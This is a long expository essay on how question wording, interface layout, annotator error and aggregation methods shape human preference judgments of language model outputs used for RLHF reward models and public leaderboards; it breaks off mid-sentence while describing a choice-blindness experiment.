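# How framing and interface design change human judgments of language model outputs

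## How people are asked to judge language model outputs

In human evaluation of language models, people read what a model wrote and record a judgment of it. Open-ended text rarely has one correct version to check it against, and automatic metrics agree poorly with human opinion (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*). Developers increasingly replace the human with a language model, called an LLM judge, but they still test such judges by comparing their judgments with people's.

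An annotator is a person paid or invited to give these judgments. The elicitation is the procedure the developer uses to obtain a judgment. It consists of the question, answer options, layout, order and instructions. All of these might affect the judgment, even though they are not part of the text the annotator is asked to judge.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to compare two chatbots. The prompt (the text a user sends to the model) is "Which planet is nearest to Earth, averaged over time?" Answer A reads: "Venus. Its orbit lies next to ours and it comes within about 40 million kilometers of Earth, closer than any other planet." Answer B reads: "Probably Mercury. Venus passes closer, but it spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, so over the years Mercury has the smaller average distance."

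In a pairwise comparison, an annotator chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt. For example, after reading a page of instructions, the annotator might see the prompt with two answers side by side below it, answer "Which response is better?" by clicking A, B or tie, and type a sentence of explanation. In an absolute rating, the annotator scores one output on a scale, such as 1 to 7. Some projects collect both. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first scored each answer alone on matters such as safety and factual grounding, then compared the answers side by side.

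The task is invented, but every part of it has real counterparts, which developers handle differently. Prompts, for example, come from different sources. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers in seven languages, took 100 of its 125 English prompts from an existing test set and favored ones that need no specialist knowledge. On Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes, people type in their own prompts, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Hired annotators, unlike Arena's visitors, have to guess what a stranger wanted. This is presumably why *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) told annotators to imagine they had posed the query themselves and to think about what they would like to see in a response.

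Studies and platforms also differ in the question they ask. Asking which answer is "better" leaves the annotator to decide what counts, as does Arena's request to pick the answer that "best fits your needs" (*How It Works*). Mikhailov and colleagues instead asked five questions about each pair: which response better completes the request, which is more human-like, which is more truthful, which is less harmful, and which is best overall. The question strongly affected how often annotators declared a tie, from 13.8% of judgments of overall quality to 94.6% of safety judgments on the same pairs. *PADMÉ* (2026), which collected comparisons of conversations with AI agents, told annotators to judge one named criterion "and nothing else", even if the conversation that won on it had failed at its task.

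The response options that annotators are given also affect the result. Mikhailov and colleagues offered A, B, tie and "I am not sure". *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) made annotators choose one output and let them add a confidence rating, which was used to flag doubtful pairs for a second look. NVIDIA uses five grades, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", to compare outputs from models that answer questions about driving footage, and lets annotators mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 25 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 60 have no preference. With a tie button, the developer sees that split. Without one, the 60 have to pick an answer. If they split evenly, A wins 55 to 45. If they all pick the answer on the left, A wins 85 to 15 when it is on the left and loses 75 to 25 when it is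 on the right.

Designers usually shuffle the positions of the answers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a comparison of AI answers with real answers from an online platform, randomized which answer appeared on the left and also hid vote counts, timestamps and author names. Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count toward the official ranking.

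Instructions also affect which outputs get judged. *PRIMEAPE* instructed annotators to reject a pair if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes or if either model had refused to respond, and they rejected 245 of 2,450 pairs. These rules are sensible for a study of answer quality, but models often refuse dangerous requests, and a safety question asked only about pairs without refusals will miss that behavior.

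Some interfaces give annotators help on the screen. The *PADMÉ* interface had buttons that opened the agent's tool list and the policy it had to follow. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, annotators first judged two responses on their own. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the two and could revise their judgment. The designers wanted to catch oversights without anchoring, in which a suggestion seen beforehand influences a later judgment.

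Evaluations also differ in who the judges are and how much time they get. Mikhailov and colleagues used 15 annotators, who completed five training examples and earned $25 an hour on average. The annotators spent about 12 minutes on each pair, for which they were paid roughly $5 and gave five judgments and five written reasons. On Arena, anyone can vote without training.

### What the judgments are for

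Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, in an extract reproduced by ConductAtlas, lists the work of its paid annotators as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection feeds training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. The prediction comes from a reward model, and the link between clicks and reward is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

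P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the difference is 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers use the scores to calculate the probability that an annotator would choose one answer over another, and they adjust the network's weights to maximize the probability of the choices annotators made across all the recorded pairs.

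The click on Venus raises the score of answer A relative to answer B. The formula has no term for why the annotator clicked, so confidence, brevity, a wrong belief about astronomy and a habit of picking the left-hand answer all affect the reward model in the same way. RLHF then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind this procedure: each person has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and pooling people who disagree recovers the true signal.

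Public leaderboards use the same formula with one score per model instead of one per answer. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Arena rescales its scores to resemble chess ratings. Under the chess convention, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (IT Home), gives margins of error of 10 points either way for the leader, which had 4,262 votes, and 5 for the runner-up, which had 27,193, so the two are nearly tied. More votes would narrow those margins, but the margins reflect only chance variation in which votes came in. They would be the same even if a different question or page layout would have reversed the order.

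Human judgments are also used to estimate how often a model's answers contain falsehoods or harmful advice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had annotators mark each output yes or no for ten kinds of error, including harmful content and factual mistakes, while a different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Study design can distort error rates more easily than it distorts rankings. If a lax question makes annotators miss half of every model's errors, the ranking stays the same, but the published error rates are half the true ones.

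### Agreeing and being wrong

Researchers usually check annotations by measuring agreement, which tests reliability, or how far repeated judgments agree with one another. Judgments can be reliable without being valid, where validity is how far a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose ten annotators judge the two answers to the planet question. Asked "Which response is more truthful?", nine choose Venus, and the same nine choose it again a month later. Their judgments are highly reliable, but they are not a valid measure of truth, because the right answer is Mercury, for the reason that answer B gives. The same judgments might still be valid if the developer claims only that they measure which answer people find convincing.

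Hosking and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with a statistic where 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, and they consider these scores good. In a second experiment, they carefully checked 300 outputs themselves and compared their labels with the crowd's. The crowd had underestimated the rate of factual errors, and by more when the answer had an assertive tone. Researchers call such carefully checked labels gold labels and use them to score annotators' accuracy. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

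Agreement can also hide a misreading of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator would give the same verdicts every week and pass any consistency check, but would not be measuring what the developer intended.

Low reliability is still a problem, because judgments that change at random when people are asked again cannot measure anything. Elangovan and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable, and they attribute this partly to studies designed with vague guidelines, overly complex tasks, and too few annotators.

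### Showing that the design caused a shift

It is hard to interpret a difference between two sets of judgments. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators rated 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French pairs as ties on naturalness. The French answers may have read equally well, or the few people who judged them may have used the tie button more freely. The review process may also have played a part, since the project lead checked the French submissions while the Hindi annotators checked each other's. Because the languages differ in all these respects at once, we can't tell from the figures which one caused the gap.

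The wording of a question may also influence judgments. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, contrast "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" with the neutral "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?" The first question assumes that A is more fluent. If it produced more votes for A, that would be a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by wording or context when the thing being judged stays the same. Schoch and colleagues offer the pair as a hypothetical example and did not test it. Only 8 of the 51 human evaluation studies they examined, from 2019 and 2020, reported the wording of their questions, so readers of the others could not check whether it was leading.

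To run the experiment, a researcher could recruit 400 annotators and randomly assign each one the leading question or the neutral one. Everyone would judge the same two sentences on the same page. Random assignment would spread careful readers and people who like long sentences about equally across the two groups, along with people who have traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference between the groups' answers would then come from the wording or from chance, and the researcher can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Suppose 70% of 200 annotators choose A under the leading question and 55% of 200 choose it under the neutral one. With one judgment per person, the standard error of that 15-point gap is about 5 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

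If the researcher let annotators pick their version, or ran one version in March and the other in June, the calculation would be meaningless because the groups might have differed from the start. If the second version also had a new layout, the experiment would show that the changes together made a difference, but not which of them was responsible.

Researchers need a gold label, or some other standard outside the experiment, to tell which version gave the better judgments, because random assignment does not reveal this. Without one, they disagree about what a 15-point gap would mean. The most familiar view is that annotators hold a stable opinion of the two outputs and the wording adds error to it. On this view, more judgments or a better statistical model can remove the error, provided the errors do not all lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have such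 an opinion. They argue that people often form a preference while answering, especially on questions about values, in which case there is no true figure for either wording to distort.

*PrivacyAlign* revised its annotation task through internal practice runs and three pilots with five annotators each. The team set a minimum length for explanations, added warnings about contradictory answers and simplified the instructions. They expected and wanted these changes to affect the annotators' judgments.

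For the planet question, they could all agree that the better wording is the one that leads more annotators to choose Mercury. One prompt in *PRIMEAPE* asks how to comfort a friend whose dog has just died. If two wordings of the question put to annotators produced different winners for that prompt, a developer would have no answer key and would still have to decide which set of choices to train on.

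## The case that annotator errors average out

If two wordings produced different winners for the prompt about the dead dog, a developer might pool the two sets of choices and collect more. Pooling makes sense if one answer really is better and each annotator sees that imperfectly. Some annotators skim, some misread the prompt, and some would have chosen differently an hour later, but errors that favor neither answer should roughly cancel out.

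### Quality plus noise

In the simplest model of annotator error, answers A and B have qualities a and b. An annotator perceives each quality with some random error and picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap a - b is then the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, or the log-odds. An annotator who picks the better answer 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33, so the gap is about 0.85. With more careless annotators, the same two answers would have a smaller gap.

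Early RLHF papers adopted this model with little discussion. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking.

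Leaderboards still rely on the same idea. In *Chatbot Arena*, which described Arena under its earlier name, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume that each model has a "true score" and estimate it from votes. Arena now tells visitors that the more they vote, the "more reliable and representative" the leaderboard becomes. Constantin (2026) says in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

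At least some annotator error looks random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again three days later, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people who pick the answer they really prefer 80% of the time would match that figure, since they would pick it twice in 64% of cases and the other answer twice in 4%. Even Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that annotators always have a preference to measure, accept that the standard model plausibly fits many RLHF tasks, particularly where one answer is clearly better.

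### Why a majority does better than its members

Suppose five annotators judge a pair, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837. With 25 annotators it would be about 0.98. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options, are equally competent and independent, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (for odd numbers) and approaches certainty.

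Errors can also average out across pairs, even if only one person judges each pair. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' choices, and it agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. The annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. One would expect this result if the annotators' individual errors partly canceled out during training. The comparison used only about 320 examples, though, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those examples were a poor sample.

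Chiang and colleagues had graduate students carefully fact-check the answers in 160 Arena comparisons. Arena's visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of their votes, and the two students who judged those comparisons preferred it in 89% and 87%. Random errors would produce this pattern, because they pull win rates towards 50% without reversing them. But the visitors agreed less with the students than the students did with each other, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Overlooking factual errors is a systematic error, because it helps whichever model makes more of them.

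### When annotators make the same mistake

Bai and colleagues' annotators often preferred answers that contained web links, even when the links did not work. Asking a second annotator would not help much if that person doesn't click the links either.

Suppose one pair in five contains such a trap. Each annotator is right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, which is still 70% overall. A majority of five is right on 94% of the ordinary pairs but only 16% of the traps, or 79% overall instead of 84%. A thousand annotators would raise this to just 80%, because the majority would be right on almost every ordinary pair and wrong on almost every trap. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

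*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth. If γ is the correlation between two voters' errors, n voters are worth

n/(1 + (n - 1)γ)

With γ = 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. In the example with traps, γ is about 0.19, and the vote share of the five annotators varies as much as that of 2.8 independent ones.

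*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that the correlation alone does not determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose instead that everyone is right on 30% of pairs, and that on the other 70% each annotator is right 57% of the time. The average accuracy is again 70% and the correlation is about 0.18, but the majority in a large enough group would be right on every pair. The majority's accuracy depends on whether some pairs mislead most annotators, and a developer needs gold labels to find that out.

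*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) ran a test of this kind on LLM judges, not people. It measured each judge's typical errors on 1,000 items with gold labels, simulated how accurate the majority would be if those errors were independent, and compared this with the majority's actual accuracy. The nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Human annotators may share fewer errors than language models do, but agreement rates can't show this. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is the rate expected from independent annotators whether each is right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time.

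### What swapping sides cancels

The layout of the page can also cause shared errors, since every annotator sees the same layout. Designers can remove some of these errors by swapping the answers' positions. Suppose answer A is better by 0.2 in log-odds, and whichever answer is on the left gets an extra 0.1. A's advantage is then 0.3 on the left and 0.1 on the right, which averages to the correct 0.2. But if annotators also favor long answers and A is longer, that might add 0.3 on either side, and swapping wouldn't remove it.

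| Effects at work | A wins on the left | A wins on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Quality and side | 57.4% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Quality, side and length | 64.6% | 59.9% | 62.2% |

Swapping the answers' positions roughly cancels the side advantage, because it helps A half the time and B the other half. The stronger the side preference, the less accurate the average. If the left-hand answer got an extra 2 in log-odds, A would win 90% of the time on the left and 14% on the right, for an average of 52%. That understates A's lead but doesn't reverse it, and a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for side would recover the 55%. Side preferences can be much smaller in practice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second answer about five percentage points more often than the first.

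Swapping sides does not remove the length advantage, because A's answers are longer on either side. This advantage could reverse the ranking. If A were worse by 0.2, the 0.3 advantage from length would outweigh this, and A would win 52.5% of comparisons. The worse model would be ahead about two times in three after 100 votes, and almost certainly after 10,000. Arena has an optional adjustment for length and formatting, called style control, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* implements as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. But if people want longer answers because they find them more useful, the 0.3 is part of the quality and a developer should not remove it.

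Pairwise comparisons also cancel errors that affect both answers equally. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of visitors who voted "both are bad" on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, though, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, because visitors had become equally harder to please with both models. Anyone reading only the "both are bad" votes would have thought the models were getting worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift from a model's results by estimating it from votes on other models, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

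### How many people judge each pair

Errors average out if annotators make them independently and if the effects of the design do not depend on which model wrote the answer. A developer who wants to know which of two particular answers is better also needs several judgments of that pair.

The 2022 datasets mostly lacked judgments of the same comparison from several annotators. Ouyang and colleagues had a single annotator judge most comparisons, to save money, and Bai and colleagues had one annotator choose between two answers at each turn of a conversation. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking, but one person made them all in one sitting. When the team shuffled these comparisons together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. On Arena, visitors write their own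 prompts, so a pair of answers normally gets one vote.

Some newer datasets have more judgments per item. *HelpSteer2-Preference* and its successor, the 40,476-pair *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used three to five annotators per pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. MultiPref has four judgments for each of its 10,461 pairs, but when *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models, it kept one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

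One judgment per item may be enough to rank models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, rankings were more stable with one rating on each item than with two ratings on half as many items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since the first study tried at most two ratings per item and the second tested statistical significance instead of the stability of rankings. Neither measure would reveal a shared preference for long answers, because that preference would also be reproducible.

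Collecting several judgments also reveals disagreement, though developers often discard it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if those three were far apart. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If errors are independent, the procedure removes noise. But if four out of five annotators think Venus is the planet nearest to Earth on average, it is likely to remove the correct answer, Mercury.

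Much of the disagreement between annotators may not be error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators more than slightly preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, the dataset behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They identified likely causes for a sample of these disagreements from each dataset, often finding more than one per pair. Different preferences about answer length contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%.

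If the aim is to estimate what share of people prefer each answer, collecting more judgments helps even when annotators differ in taste, provided they resemble the people the developer cares about. But the developer should then train on the individual judgments, not on majority votes. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of five will choose A 84% of the time, and a reward model trained on the majority votes will learn 84% instead of 70%. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows mathematically that fitting a model to every individual label gives the right probabilities and makes better use of the data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes a similar distinction on philosophical grounds. Condorcet's reasoning can justify a majority label on a question of fact, such as which planet is nearest. On a question about community standards, such as whether an answer is offensive,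 Coyne argues for keeping the percentages, because the developer is trying to measure the spread of opinion.

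## The case that the question helps create the preference

Keeping the percentages makes sense if every annotator has an opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should first check whether they do. Researchers have worked hard on how to combine judgments and, more recently, on how to represent people who disagree, but in both cases they assume that the judgments express preferences. If some don't, better ways of combining them won't help. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a social science problem because psychologists and survey researchers have studied it for sixty years.

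### Opinions formed while answering

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that had asked the same people the same policy questions at different times. On many issues, many people's earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones. Converse called these answers non-attitudes, meaning that the people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

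In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then bid more for the one they had turned down. No fixed ranking of the two gambles could produce both answers. Slovic later argued that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at that moment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on framing also suggests this. People choose differently depending on whether a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate", even though the two descriptions are equivalent.

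Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who proposed that people hold a mix of considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose annotators compare two replies to the prompt about comforting a friend whose dog has died, one offering sympathy and the other practical advice, and choose whichever fits the consideration they think of first. Under one set of instructions, 60% think of warmth first, but only 40% do under another set whose examples all involve practical advice. With a thousand annotators, either percentage would be precise and repeatable. A Bradley-Terry model would fit both sets of choices, because random variation in which consideration comes to mind can't be distinguished from random error. Averaging over many annotators reduces that variation but doesn't remove the effect of the instructions.

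### Four kinds of response

A developer can't tell from a single click whether the annotator had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose collecting several responses under different conditions and checking whether they match. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | How it arises | Sign to look for | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Different answers to the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
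| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment from whatever stands out | Different answers when only the wording changes | Improve the elicitation |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | High scores for obvious failures, or choices that change with the order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real taste or value | The same answers across times, wordings and orders | Use it for training |

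The simplest test is to repeat some items later and calculate

temporal consistency = repeated items judged the same way both times / all repeated items

An annotator who picks at random between two options will score about 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two ratings on a 100-point scale as the same if they differ by no more than, say, 15 points. The tests for wording and order use the same formula, with reworded items or swapped answers in place of exact repeats. Another test checks whether an annotator takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value, such as privacy.

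Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. An annotator who thinks two answers are equally good, and has no tie button, might also pick at random and score 0.5, so that score doesn't necessarily mean the annotator has no opinion.

The annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass all of these tests, because that reading never changes. On the prompt about the dead dog, this annotator would keep choosing the reply with more information, while another who reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" would keep choosing the sympathetic one. Both have genuine preferences, but they are answering different questions. They might agree completely about what a grieving friend needs. A developer who mistook this for a difference in values might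 build a personalized model for each of them, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

Defining "helpful" may not be enough, because annotators still have to interpret the definition. Researchers can instead interview annotators about how they understood the question. They can also look for groups of annotators who answer alike on related questions but differently on this one.

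### The same answer scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgments in two existing datasets. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 cases in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

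Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. One annotator had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another had given scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude, because they could not imagine a preference that would explain such scores, and the Kanye case as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In total, they counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

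These counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. All 44 cases had failed the same test, because the scores changed when nothing else did. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by what the exchange was about and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that the 44 cases can't show how common each kind of response is, because they selected only inconsistent ones.

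Kirk and colleagues had made a similar check without that selection. They also found 44 cases, by coincidence, in which one person had scored identical answers to the same prompt. The median gap between those scores was 1 point, and the mean was 5.8. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35 points on average. Both samples are small and include many greetings, but they suggest that annotators usually agree with themselves much more than with each other.

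The inconsistent scores also probably did not come from separate occasions. In PRISM, different models answered the opening prompt, but each later page showed two answers from the same model side by side. Two identical answers from one model most likely appeared on the same page, and an annotator who noticed this might have scored one and ignored the other. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it. Several of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples include a score of 50, so some of the non-attitudes they report may be sliders that nobody moved.

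### The same request in different words

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has no exact repeats but does have similar prompts. Its 100 annotators rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They judged what a user might ask, not what a model answered. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and compared each annotator's two ratings within each pair. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons, or about 36%.

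That figure overstates the inconsistency. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked the same about teenagers. By their classification, about 106 of the 240 gaps came from annotators who correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher rating.

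The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
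| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Many annotators gave the two app prompts very different ratings, but the means were almost the same, as one would expect if individual errors average out. For the reactor prompts, the mean fell by 15 points, and asking more annotators would not remove that gap. One annotator rated the first wording 100 and the second 0.

However, the reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could reasonably think the second sounds more like an engineer's goal. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Because nobody rated exactly the same prompt twice, it is impossible to tell how much of an individual's 30-point gap came from the wording and how much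 from ordinary variation. An experiment could separate these by giving some annotators the same wording twice and others both wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues deliberately varied the wording in a survey, but it had only 15 participants.

### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Developers could respond by dropping the least consistent annotators. To see what this would do to harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

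inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance for random prompts

The random prompts come from the same annotator's ratings, so the ratio accounts for some people using more of the scale than others. A ratio of 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a weak or absent preference.

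The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority votes by five annotators, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed results, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed for the consistent half and 11 changed for the inconsistent half. The 18.6% probably combines the two. Some verdicts would also change if a developer dropped half the annotators at random, because *PluriHarms* contains many borderline prompts.

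Whether the filter removes noise depends on why the ratings vary. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator's ratings might well vary within a theme. Suppose five prompts concern self-harm. One annotator rates them all 90 because of the topic, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous an answer would be. The first annotator's ratio is 0, and the second's could easily be near 1. The filter would keep the annotator who judged by topic and drop the one who read more closely, and the average harm rating would rise from 70 to 90. Ghafouri and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

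Having annotators rate the same prompts again later would help show whether the filter removes noise or a point of view. It would be removing noise if the more lenient annotators changed their ratings more than others did, and a point of view if they gave the same ratings again.

A developer might not notice that this point of view is missing. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ones. But annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. Filtering could therefore remove many of the lenient judgments while leaving the mix of genders and political views about the same. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better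 reward model.

### Why annotators disagree with each other

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement between people instead of inconsistency within one person. They sorted the causes into ten categories and concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One answer described the model as a robust and scalable server, and the other showed a command line ready for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the prompt. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each of the two datasets they examined. In MultiPref, another fifth involved two answers that both declined the request or challenged its premise, but in different ways.

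This is evidence against treating disagreement as error, but it doesn't show that the annotators' tastes were stable. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, and each annotator had judged a pair only once. Someone who chose the shorter answer may always prefer short answers, or may just have noticed the length that day. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

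Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual judgment instead of the majority vote did not solve this, partly because a Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single score. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best it can do is give both the same score, which is also what it should do if no annotator has a preference.

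Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that also predicts how much people's opinions of an answer vary. On MultiPref, it scored 0.615 at identifying pairs of answers that annotators strongly disagreed about, while a standard model trained on majority votes scored 0.458. Guessing would score 0.5. The two models were about equally good at predicting which answer annotators would choose.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

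If people form preferences while answering a question, they might not notice when someone switches their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with 50 online annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the annotator the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the annotator had selected it. The page did not show the other answer or say whether this one had been A or B.

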